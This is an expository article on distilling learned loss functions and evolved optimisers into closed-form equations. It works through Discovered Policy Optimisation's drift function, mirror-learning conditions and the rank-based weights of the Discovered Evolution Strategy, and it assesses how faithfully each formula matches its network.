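# Turning learned loss functions and evolved optimisers into equations

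## Learned objectives, evolved optimisers and what an equation for one must do

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters. The loss function reduces the network's errors to a single number, and the optimiser uses the slope of that number to change the parameters. People designed nearly all the loss functions and optimisers in everyday use, but since the early 1990s researchers have also looked for them by automatic search. Such a search produces a learned objective (a loss function, or part of one, that no person wrote) or a learned optimiser (an update rule found the same way). The result sometimes works better than the hand-made version, but very often it is a small neural network with thousands of weights or a program full of redundant steps, and a person who reads it learns almost nothing. Researchers therefore try to recover a short equation from it, and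 then have to work out how far to trust that equation.

### What a loss function and an optimiser do

Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $f(\theta)$ for the loss. For a network that sorts images into classes, the usual choice of $f$ is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A confident mistake costs a great deal. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, and gradient descent steps the other way:

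$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla f(\theta_t)$$

The step size, or learning rate, is $\alpha$. In practice the gradient comes from a small random batch of examples, so it is noisy; call this noisy version $g_t$. Momentum smooths it with a running average:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha m_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the newest gradient has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081. Noise tends to cancel out and persistent directions remain.

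Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps a second running average, this time of the squared gradient, and divides by its square root:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \delta}$$

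Every operation applies to each parameter separately. The divisions by $1-\beta^t$ correct for both averages starting at zero, and the constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. The suggested defaults are $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$. Adam remains among the most common optimisers in deep learning, according to the *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), and learned optimisers are usually compared with it.

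Adam's formula also lets us derive properties of the optimiser without running an experiment. Multiplying every gradient by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ by $c$, so the step doesn't change (ignoring $\delta$), whatever the gradients are. Kingma and Ba also derived from the formula that a single step seldom moves a parameter by much more than $\alpha$.

### The two loops of meta-training

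To search for an optimiser, one replaces the hand-written update with a function $u_\phi$ that has adjustable numbers $\phi$ of its own:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - u_\phi(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is whatever information the rule may use at step $t$, such as the current gradient and averages of past ones. The inner loop is ordinary training with this rule for $T$ steps. The outer loop, or meta-training, adjusts $\phi$ so that the inner loop goes well. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, write the goal as

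$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} w_t f(\theta_t) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a collection of training tasks and the weights $w_t$ determine which moments of training count. All the weight on the last step rewards only the final loss. Equal weights reward quick progress throughout, and they give the search more to learn from, which is why Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, set every $w_t$ to 1. What goes into the procedure is a set of tasks, a form for $u_\phi$ and a measure of success. What comes out is one frozen $\phi$, which people then apply to tasks that were not in the set.

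*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard design. A three-layer network runs once for each parameter of the model in training. It takes that parameter's gradient, momentum and similar features as input and outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $\rho$. The parameter then moves by $\lambda_1 d\, e^{\lambda_2 \rho}$, with both constants usually set to 0.001. The same network is used for every parameter, so its size does not depend on the size of the model. The meta-training tasks can be tiny. Huang and colleagues used tasks that train a one-layer network of width 32 on four image datasets at 8×8 pixels.

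For a learned objective, the optimiser is a standard one and $\phi$ defines the loss instead. The outer loop must score candidates by an outside measure, such as accuracy on held-out data or the reward an agent collects. If it used each candidate's own loss, a loss that was always zero would score best.

The idea predates modern deep learning. In 1991 *Learning a synaptic learning rule* treated the rule for changing a neural network's connections as a parametric function shared by many neurons, and proposed fitting its parameters by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier evolved the form of the rule itself, rather than tuning a fixed form, in *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule* (1994). Their *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (1995) studied how well a rule fitted on some tasks carries over to others. In 2000 Runarsson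 and Jonsson replaced the simple parametric rule with a neural network. By 2016 Andrychowicz and colleagues had trained a two-layer recurrent network, with 20 units per layer, as an optimiser. It beat tuned versions of Adam and other standard methods on the kinds of problem used in its meta-training.

### Three ways to run the outer loop

An inner training run is a long chain of differentiable steps, so backpropagation can in principle calculate how the final loss depends on $\phi$. Andrychowicz and colleagues did this, but they ignored terms that need second derivatives and backpropagated through only 20 steps at a time of 100-step training runs. Long chains make such gradients explode or vanish. Short segments control this but bias the search, because they leave out effects that appear only later. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) list this bias as a drawback of the method in *How Should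 We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

Evolution strategies need no derivatives of the training run. Let $F(\phi)$ be the score at the end of a complete inner run. Draw random vectors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ from a standard normal distribution, train once with each perturbed setting $\phi + \sigma \xi_i$, and combine the scores:

$$\nabla_\phi F \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\phi + \sigma \xi_i)\, \xi_i$$

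The algorithm then moves $\phi$ a little along this estimate and repeats the process. Perturbations that led to high scores contribute most to the estimate. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the formula amounts to measuring slopes along random directions. On average, it gives the exact gradient of a version of $F$ blurred with width $\sigma$. They test each $\xi_i$ together with $-\xi_i$ to reduce the noise.

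This requires many training runs. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) ran 672 generations of 32 candidates each, about 21,500 complete training runs for one learned objective. A fast physics simulator kept this to two days on four GPUs. Huang and colleagues use a variant, persistent evolution strategies, which updates $\phi$ after every 50 inner steps and carries the accumulated perturbations forward so that the truncation adds no bias.

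Another approach is to evolve programs, where each candidate is an expression or a piece of code in the form of a tree. Mutation changes a variable, constant or operation, crossover swaps branches between two candidates, and selection keeps the better ones. Most changes are useless, so the search must try many candidates. Goldie and colleagues cite 30,000 evaluations for a single run of the search that produced the optimiser Lion, even though that search started from hand-made optimisers. They left direct program evolution out of their experiments because it takes too much compute in reinforcement learning, where every evaluation needs a simulator. In a newer variant, a language model writes the next candidate, and tens of evaluations may be enough.

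### Weights or symbols

The search method largely determines the form of the result. Backpropagation and evolution strategies adjust a fixed list of continuous numbers, so they usually produce network weights, while program evolution and language models produce a formula or code. *RLDiscover* (2026) divides earlier work on reinforcement learning in much the same way, separating parameterised objectives and neural update rules from searched programs. Learned losses for classification show the same split. The examples in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) include a recurrent network that updates a loss network during training, and Genetic Loss-function Optimization, which searches over the shape of the loss without gradients.

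None of the networks is big by current standards. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) has 37,389 parameters. Goldie and colleagues compare a learned optimiser of about 1,000 weights with a learned reinforcement-learning rule of about 200,000. Even the smallest of these has far too many weights for a person to understand by reading them. A program is readable in principle, and a closed form (a finite formula built from standard functions) is easier still to read.

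Some optimisers are only partly opaque because they combine a neural network with hand-written formulas. In *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), a small network computes a raw step, and hand-written formulas then orthogonalise and rescale it.

When the search produces only a network's weights, an equation has to come afterwards. A person may write one after studying plots of the network's behaviour, or symbolic regression (an automatic search over formulas) may fit one to its inputs and outputs. Either way, the result is a surrogate equation, a stand-in for the network.

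### Policy, advantage and PPO's clipped objective

Some of the most closely studied learned objectives come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, and $\pi$ is its policy. The advantage

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

compares two forecasts of total future reward, $Q$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and $V$ if it simply follows its policy. A positive advantage means the action was better than the agent's average behaviour in that state. The probability ratio

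$$r = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

records how much an update has changed the action's probability. At $r = 1$ nothing has changed, and at $r = 1.5$ the action has become half as likely again.

The obvious thing to maximise is the average of $rA$. But the agent estimated $A$ from data that the old policy collected, and if the new policy moves far away the estimates no longer apply. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a cheap remedy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) maximises

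$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \min\big( rA,\; \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A \big) \right]$$

where the clip function forces $r$ into the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Four cases show how it works.

| $A$ | $r$ | $rA$ | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | still pushes $r$ up |
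| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none: the objective is flat in $r$ |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none: the objective is flat in $r$ |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | pushes $r$ back down |

The incentive disappears once the policy has moved far enough in the direction that improves the objective, but it remains when the policy has moved the wrong way. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. Clipping limits the incentive but not the ratio itself, which can still leave the interval (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026).

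The difference between $rA$ and the clipped objective acts as a penalty on changing the policy too much. Penalties of this kind, which are zero when the policy does not change, are known as drift functions. Lu and colleagues replaced PPO's penalty with a neural network. They gave it only transformations of $r$ and $A$ as inputs, partly to make the result easier to analyse, since a function of two quantities can be shown on a single plot.

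### Scoring the match: R²

The most common score for a surrogate equation is R², the share of the variation in the original's outputs that the equation accounts for on a given set of inputs. If the original outputs are $y_i$, with mean $\bar y$, and the equation gives $\hat y_i$, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Suppose a learned optimiser outputs steps of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on five inputs, and the equation gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared distances of the optimiser's steps from their mean of 2 add up to 10, so R² is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. An equation that always gave 2 would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. Without the fifth input, the same equation would have scored a perfect 1, so R² means little unless we know which inputs were tested. Zheng and colleagues accepted 0.88 for one of their equations,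 but whether such a score is good enough depends on what the equation is for.

### What people want from an equation

An equation for a learned loss function or evolved optimiser may have to describe what the search found, replace the original in use, or permit proofs, and the requirements differ for each purpose.

A description has to get the mechanism right but can leave out detail. People want one because an idea is easier to reuse than a set of weights. Someone who learns that a search has rediscovered momentum, or found a useful asymmetry in how to treat good and bad actions, can put that into another algorithm. A description also helps with troubleshooting, and Goldie and colleagues add a safety reason, which is that people who can read a training algorithm can better analyse how it behaves.

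The test of an equation that replaces a learned loss function or optimiser is how well models train with it compared with the original. An equation can pass even if nobody finds it illuminating. The main attraction of replacing a recurrent optimiser is saving memory, because the optimiser has to store its own weights and a hidden state for the parameters it trains. Zheng and colleagues turned one into a formula and could then continue meta-training on ResNet-50, an image network with 23.5 million parameters, in under 30 GB of GPU memory.

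For proofs the standard is stricter, because a property must hold for every input, not just those tested. The theory that Lu and colleagues rely on guarantees that each policy update does no harm, and that the policy converges to an optimal one, provided the drift function is never negative and both its value and its slope are zero at $r = 1$. (It also assumes that each update maximises the objective exactly, which deep reinforcement learning only approximates.) If the drift function has a closed form, checking these conditions on it takes a few lines of calculus. A network can also be designed to meet them whatever its weights, as Lu and colleagues did by leaving out bias terms and adding a final operation that cuts off negative values, but this works only for properties someone has thought of in advance.

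All three jobs bear on the practical problem of predicting how a training rule will behave in a new setting. The 2016 optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues still worked when they doubled the width of the network it was training or added a layer, but failed when they changed the activation function. Nobody could have predicted that from its weights. VeLO, a much larger learned optimiser from 2022, took 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training, yet Moudgil and colleagues report that it did not generalise to tasks beyond 600 million parameters. Results have since improved a good deal. Celo2 needed 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably. A version of Celo2 meta-trained with Huang and colleagues' newer method beat both AdamW, a variant of Adam, and Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, on two smaller language models, though Muon was still better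 at 1.3 billion parameters.

Researchers learned where these rules work by trying them. With an equation, they can work out beforehand what happens when, for example, gradients are a thousand times larger than any in meta-training. The result applies to the original rule only if the equation still matches it for gradients that large, and the ordinary training data used to fit a surrogate equation may not include any.

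## Deriving a formula by hand from plots and ablations

If a learned rule depends on only two quantities, one plot can show its whole behaviour, and a person can look for a short function with the same shape. Lu and colleagues did this in 2022 for a reinforcement-learning loss. In *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022) used ablations to help derive a formula for a learned search method. They replaced one learned component at a time with something fixed and measured how far performance fell. Each group then ran its formula in place of the network.

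### Mirror learning and its conditions on a drift function

The network that Lu and colleagues trained computes a drift function, the penalty on changing the policy. The theory behind it comes from Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*. A mirror-learning algorithm replaces the current policy $\pi_k$ with

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{N}(\pi_k)} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \beta_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \nu_k}\big[\mathfrak{D}_{\pi_k}(\pi|s)\big]$$

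Here $\mathcal{N}(\pi_k)$ is the set of candidate policies (possibly all policies), $\beta_k$ and $\nu_k$ are distributions over states (possibly the same one), and $\mathfrak{D}$ is the drift. The update maximises the expected advantage minus the drift over the candidate policies.

Condition 1 prevents an update from making the policy worse by requiring that a valid drift is never negative and is zero when $\pi = \pi_k$. Keeping the old policy scores exactly zero, because its average advantage over its own actions and its drift are both zero. The policy that maximises the objective therefore scores at least zero, so its expected advantage is at least as large as its drift. From this, Kuba and colleagues derive that the return never falls from one update to the next.

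Condition 2, that the slope of the drift is also zero at $\pi = \pi_k$, prevents the algorithm from getting stuck. If the current policy is not optimal, some small change to it raises the expected advantage in proportion to the size of the change. A penalty with zero slope grows more slowly than that, so the gain from a small enough change exceeds the penalty, and the policies' returns converge to the optimal return.

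PPO meets both conditions. Its drift is whatever clipping takes away from $rA$:

$$rA - \min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big) = \max\big(0,\ [\,r - \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,]\,A\big)$$

This is zero whenever $r$ lies inside the clipping interval, so its value and slope both vanish at $r = 1$. At $r = 1.5$ and $A = 1$, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, it equals 0.3.

The theorem gives the same guarantee to a huge family of algorithms, including those with a drift of zero everywhere. Kuba and colleagues tested four drifts, including zero, on three toy problems, and all four reached the optimal return. We therefore can't use the theory to predict which drift will best train a large neural network, where each update only approximates the maximisation. Lu and colleagues used a search to choose one.

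### A drift network that is valid whatever its weights

In this design, the drift is the average of a function $f$ over the old policy's actions. A small network computes $f$ from eight inputs: $u$, $u^2$, $uA$ and $u^2A$, each calculated once with $u = 1-r$ and once with $u = \log r$. The network has one hidden layer of 128 tanh units and no bias terms, for a total of 8 × 128 + 128 = 1,152 weights. At $r = 1$ all eight inputs are zero, and because there are no biases, the output is zero too.

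A last operation, $\max(0,\ x - 10^{-6})$, removes negative values. The shift makes $x - 10^{-6}$ slightly negative at $r = 1$ and, by continuity, near it, so $f$ is flat there. Without the shift, a network output such as $0.1(r-1)$ would give $f$ a kink at $r = 1$, which violates condition 2.

Just before this last operation, Lu and colleagues add PPO's drift to the network's output, so the search starts close to PPO. If PPO's drift were already the best possible, the network could learn to output zero.

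They meta-trained the network on a single task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot in the Brax simulator learns to run. Each of the roughly 21,500 training runs lasted 30 million simulation steps, and the score was the average return of the finished policy. Performance was still rising when they stopped. They also meta-trained networks on other Brax tasks, and the results generally looked alike, so they analysed the Ant network. They named the algorithm Learnt Policy Optimisation.

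A separate network that started from scratch, without PPO's drift, did much worse. It learned to clip at a fixed ratio, as PPO does, but only for actions with negative advantage.

### What the slope map showed

To see what the network had learned, Lu and colleagues drew a heat map with $r$ on the horizontal axis, $A$ on the vertical axis, and colour showing the slope of the objective $rA - f(r,A)$ with respect to $r$. Training makes an action more likely where the slope is positive and less likely where it is negative. Gradient ascent uses only the slope, so the map shows the objective's whole effect on a single action. *DPO Rebuttal*, an undated draft reply to the paper's reviewers (DPO here stands for Discovered Policy Optimisation), explains that Lu and colleagues did not plot the objective itself because such a plot could include components that do not depend on the policy.

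The interesting quadrants of the map are the two where the policy has already moved in the direction that improves the objective, with $A > 0$ and $r > 1$ for a good action, or $A < 0$ and $r < 1$ for a bad one. PPO's slope drops to zero in both quadrants once $r$ leaves the clipping interval, but the learned objective behaves differently in each.

For bad actions, the slope turns positive over a large region, "roughly corresponding to" $r < 1 - \epsilon$. Training first lowers the action's probability, but raises it again if it falls too far. Lu and colleagues call this rollback, a term from earlier work on PPO. They interpret it as keeping the agent from giving up on actions that only look poor at the moment.

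For good actions, the slope stays positive well past the point where PPO's slope drops to zero, but it shrinks as $r$ grows, and it shrinks fastest for the largest advantages. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism. They suggest that caution helps because extreme advantages may come from errors in the value estimates.

They also give a reason not to treat good and bad actions as mirror images. Raising the probability of a good action may mean exploring something new or strengthening a habit, whereas lowering the probability of a bad action always means exploring it less.

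The map also consistently had sharp spikes in the slope near $r = 1$ in the other two quadrants, but Lu and colleagues left them out of their formula. Adding the spikes did not improve performance, and the network that started from scratch had none, so they concluded that the spikes were probably artefacts of how they had built the network. The architecture permits such spikes. The shift of $10^{-6}$ guarantees a flat stretch around $r = 1$, but that stretch can be extremely narrow, and nothing limits how steep $f$ can be just beyond it.

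### The two-branch formula

From rollback and cautious optimism Lu and colleagues wrote a closed form with one branch for each sign of the advantage:

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\ (r-1)A - \alpha \tanh\big((r-1)A/\alpha\big)\big) & A \ge 0 \\[4pt] \max\big(0,\ A\log r - \beta \tanh\big(A\log r/\beta\big)\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. PPO with this drift is Discovered Policy Optimisation. It takes a few lines of code on top of an existing PPO program.

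The building block $x - \alpha\tanh(x/\alpha)$ is almost zero for small positive $x$ (about $x^3/3\alpha^2$) and approaches $x - \alpha$ for large $x$, so it barely penalises small policy changes but does penalise large ones. At $r = 1.5$ and $A = 1$, $x = 0.5$ and $2\tanh(0.25) = 0.490$, so the drift is 0.010, about a thirtieth of PPO's 0.3. For negative $x$ the expression is negative and the max operation sets it to zero, so there is no penalty when the policy has moved in the wrong direction.

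Checking the drift conditions takes one line of calculus. The slope of the first branch for $r > 1$ is $A\tanh^2((r-1)A/\alpha)$, which is zero at $r = 1$, and the second branch works the same way. The slopes of the full objective follow:

$$A\left[1 - \tanh^2\!\left(\frac{(r-1)A}{\alpha}\right)\right] \ \text{for } A>0,\ r>1; \qquad A\left[1 - \frac{1}{r}\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{A \log r}{\beta}\right)\right] \ \text{for } A<0,\ r<1$$

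In the other two quadrants the slope is just $A$. A few values show how the formula compares with PPO.

| $A$ | $r$ | Slope under PPO ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | Slope under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.8 | edge of the clip | −0.84 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0 | +2.10 |

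The first four rows show cautious optimism. At $r = 1.5$ the action with the larger advantage gets the stronger push (1.68 against 0.94), but at $r = 2$ it gets the weaker one (0.28 against 0.79). If we plot the slope against $r$ for several fixed advantages, the curves cross, and Lu and colleagues point out that the network's curves cross in the same way.

The formula also shows that $\alpha$ limits how much the policy can gain from a good action. When $r > 1$, the objective $rA - f$ for such an action simplifies to $A + \alpha\tanh((r-1)A/\alpha)$, so the gain is at most $\alpha = 2$ however far the policy moves. The branch for good actions is therefore a soft clip, with a much higher ceiling than PPO's $\epsilon A$, which is 0.2 when $A = 1$.

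For bad actions, the penalty grows like $|A|\log(1/r)$ without limit as $r$ approaches zero, which discourages reducing a bad action's probability to zero in one update. PPO's objective is flat in this region.

### Where the rollback begins

In the last rows of the table, the slope changes sign between $r = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$. For $A = -1$, it changes sign at $r \approx 0.56$, so if nothing else affected the action, an update would leave it with about 56% of its old probability.

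This doesn't quite agree with what Lu and colleagues wrote about the network. They put the change of sign at roughly $1 - \epsilon$ and concluded that the learned objective encourages $r$ to stay around that value. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ that would be 0.8, and even a wider clip of 0.3 would give 0.7. The point where the formula's slope changes sign also depends on the advantage:

| Advantage $A$ | $r$ at which rollback begins |
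|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.41 |
| −1 | 0.56 |
| −2 | 0.70 |
| −3.9 | 0.80 |

The paper's code normalises the advantages in each batch, so very few actions have an advantage as low as −3.9, which is nearly four standard deviations below the average. For most actions, the formula's rollback starts considerably later than the description suggests. Oddly, the worse an action looks, the sooner the formula stops making it less likely.

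The description may be loose (it includes the word "roughly"), or the formula may have moved the boundary. Lu and colleagues judged the match by comparing heat maps and give no R² or other measure of fit that would settle the matter. They say the formula "faithfully reproduces" the key features, and it does have both of them. Establishing exactly where the network's rollback begins would require the network itself.

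### Training with the formula

Lu and colleagues tested the formula as a replacement for the network. They trained agents with PPO, the network and the formula on eight Brax tasks, with ten random seeds each. Seven of the tasks were not used in meta-training. All three methods used the settings that Brax's developers had chosen for PPO. The formula matched the network, and both beat PPO on most tasks and varied less from run to run. Lu and colleagues also report better results than PPO on four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar suite, again with ten seeds and settings tuned for PPO.

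They also measured policy entropy on Ant, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it has settled on a few. Entropy fell during training under all three methods, but it stayed significantly higher with the network and the formula than with PPO, as one would expect from a penalty that keeps some probability on bad actions. Many algorithms add a separate bonus to the objective to keep entropy up, but here the drift function had that effect by itself.

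The formula did less well outside Brax. *DPO Rebuttal* reports that when the researchers rewrote it in PyTorch and tried it in the MuJoCo simulator, "it did not work that well", at least with PPO's settings. They thought it likely that meta-training had found an algorithm suited to one implementation, and added that Brax's version of PPO also works poorly in MuJoCo. The draft mentions no MuJoCo test of the network, so we can't tell whether the problem arose in deriving the formula or was already present in the network. The published version has only a milder warning that the approach could overfit to details of the code.

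The match in performance also doesn't show which feature matters. Lu and colleagues say that rollback and cautious optimism contribute most to the network's performance, but they did not train agents with only one of the two branches. Such an ablation would have shown which one matters, and Lange and colleagues relied on this kind of test in their own work.

### A learned evolution strategy

An evolution strategy, the kind of search that meta-trained the drift network, has an update rule of its own, and people normally write it by hand. A common version keeps a mean $m$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every dimension of the search. In each generation it draws $N$ candidates $x_1, \dots, x_N$ around the mean, scores them, gives each a weight $w_j$ and updates

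$$m \leftarrow (1-\alpha_m)\,m + \alpha_m \sum_{j} w_j x_j, \qquad \sigma \leftarrow (1-\alpha_\sigma)\,\sigma + \alpha_\sigma \sqrt{\sum_j w_j (x_j - m)^2}$$

where the $m$ in the second update is the old mean. A typical hand-written choice gives equal weights to the best half of the candidates and zero to the rest, and keeps the learning rates $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_\sigma$ fixed.

Lange and colleagues use one small network to set the weights and another to set the learning rates. The first takes three inputs for each candidate: its score relative to the others, its rank, and whether it beats the best score so far. It compares the candidates by self-attention, the central mechanism in language models, so their order in the list makes no difference. The second computes the learning rates from the time step and averages of past movement. Together the networks have fewer than 500 parameters.

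For meta-training, the researchers used classic test functions with 2 to 10 dimensions, adding noise and shifting the optimum. In each of 1,500 generations, they tried 256 versions of the strategy on 128 tasks each, about 49 million short searches in total. The learned evolution strategy also worked on problems with thousands of dimensions. When used to evolve neural networks that control simulated robots, it beat the hand-made strategies on five of seven tasks with a small budget, and on most tasks with larger budgets.

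To find out what made the difference, they removed the learned parts in turn and tested each version on the robot tasks, with five runs per version:

- With fixed weights and fixed learning rates, performance fell sharply.
- With fixed weights (the equal weights for the best half) and learned rates, it also fell.
- With learned weights and fixed rates of $\alpha_m = 1$ and $\alpha_\sigma = 0.1$, it did not fall significantly.

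So the weights mattered most, and a formula could leave out the network that sets the learning rates. Plots support this, since the learned rates changed early in a run and then quickly settled to constant values. Lange and colleagues found that every component, including the learned rates, helped in the early part of a search. But the network that set the rates sometimes failed on searches much longer than those in meta-training, a form of meta-overfitting that fixed rates avoid.

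### Weights from ranks

With the problem reduced to the weights, Lange and colleagues fed the network random scores for 256 candidates and plotted each candidate's weight against its rank. The points lay close to a smooth curve, which they approximated by

$$w_j = \text{softmax}\Big(20 \times \big[\,1 - \text{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,(\text{rank}(j)/N - 0.5)\big)\big]\Big), \qquad \beta \approx 12.5$$

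Rank 1 is the best candidate. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns the rank into a number between 0 and 1, and softmax exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the 0.6 in the drift formula. The weights for the 16 candidates per generation used in meta-training are as follows.

| Rank | Equal weights for the best half | Formula with $\beta = 12.5$ |
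|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.272 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.057 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| 9–16 | 0 | 0.000 |

The best quarter of the candidates receives 93% of the total weight, compared with 50% under the hand-written rule. The weights within that quarter are fairly even, so one lucky score can't dominate the update.

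An evolution strategy with these weights is called the Discovered Evolution Strategy. With $\beta = 12.5$ it performed about as well as the learned strategy on the robot tasks, and tuning $\beta$ improved it. Lange and colleagues describe $\beta$ as controlling the selection pressure, but the formula shows that a larger $\beta$ can mean weaker selection. Doubling $\beta$ to 25 reduces the top candidate's weight from 0.30 to 0.19, and lowering it to 5 raises the weight to 0.53. At $\beta = 0$, however, all candidates count equally. For very large $\beta$ the formula gives equal weights to the better half, which is almost exactly the rule from the ablation. The learned strategy is thus fairly similar to a familiar one, which nobody could have seen from the attention weights.

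The formula uses only the candidates' ranks, while the network also uses their scores and whether a candidate has set a new record. During a run on a walking task, Lange and colleagues saw the network sometimes put nearly all the weight on the best candidate and move straight there, and at other times average over many good ones. The formula with fixed $\beta$ can't switch like this. With 16 candidates, it gives the best one a weight of 0.30 in every generation, however large its lead. The plot behind the formula used scores drawn from a normal distribution, for which a single curve worked well, but scores in a real search may be distributed differently. Judging by the results on the robot tasks, the simplification did little harm there.

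### Hand-picked inputs and features chosen by eye

Deriving a formula this way involves many choices, and different choices might have led to a different formula. One comment in *DPO Rebuttal* is that the inputs to the drift network were cherry-picked. The researchers reply that any agent with a stochastic policy has a probability ratio and most implementations already compute a normalised advantage, so a rule that uses only these two quantities can move between tasks, unlike one that uses details of the robot's state. They admit that they chose the transformations of $r$ and $A$ "quite arbitrarily", to help the network learn complicated functions.

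Another reviewer asked whether different inputs would work as well. The researchers had tried adding cubic terms and seen no improvement. They argued that other smooth functions would not help much either, since polynomials can approximate them. For the published paper, they also meta-trained networks with several other sets of inputs, though for only 208 generations instead of 672 to save compute. All of them performed well.

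That is a fair answer for the transformations, but it doesn't cover other variables, because no polynomial in $r$ and $A$ can express a dependence on something like the remaining training time. The experiment also compared only how well agents performed and didn't check whether the heat maps still showed the same two features.

The features are harder to defend. Lu and colleagues looked at a heat map, decided that two regions were important and the spikes were not, and chose tanh and log functions that gave a similar picture. Some evidence supports these choices. The researchers tested the spikes before discarding them, networks trained on other Brax tasks had broadly similar maps, and the formula passed the replacement test. But many curves could pass that test. When a reviewer asked how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ affect performance, the researchers replied that the constants were meant to reproduce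 the network accurately and were not settings to tune. If performance hardly changes with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, passing the replacement test is little evidence that these particular values are right.

### Later uses of the slope map

In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that the missing variable, the fraction $n/N$ of training completed, matters. They gave the drift network the eight original inputs and the same eight multiplied by $n/N$. All sixteen are zero at $r = 1$, so the drift conditions still hold. They meta-trained the network on a single MinAtar game, Space Invaders, and drew the slope map for the beginning, middle and end of training.

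At the beginning the map looked much as it had in 2022, with rollback for bad actions and no clipping for good ones. By the end this had reversed, with rollback for good actions and no clipping for bad ones. The average slope also went from positive, which favours trying many actions, to negative, which favours settling on a few. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a change from optimism to pessimism. Over three seeds, the new version did significantly better than PPO and the version without the time input on a wide range of MinAtar and Brax tasks. It often overtook PPO only near the end of training.

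They did not turn the maps into a formula. Still, their result changes how we should read the one from 2022. Its two features appear to be what a network learns if it must use the same rule from start to finish, and a network that can tell the time uses them only early on. (The two networks learned from different tasks, which could also account for some of the difference.)

Goldie and colleagues call the 2022 derivation manual distillation. In 2025 they repeated the meta-training on Ant and on MinAtar and drew slope maps for every drift function they obtained. Some of the functions came from automatic distillation, and others from a language model that generated drift functions as code, starting from PPO. The language model was not given the drift network, so its functions offer a rough check on whether the two features are specific to one network.

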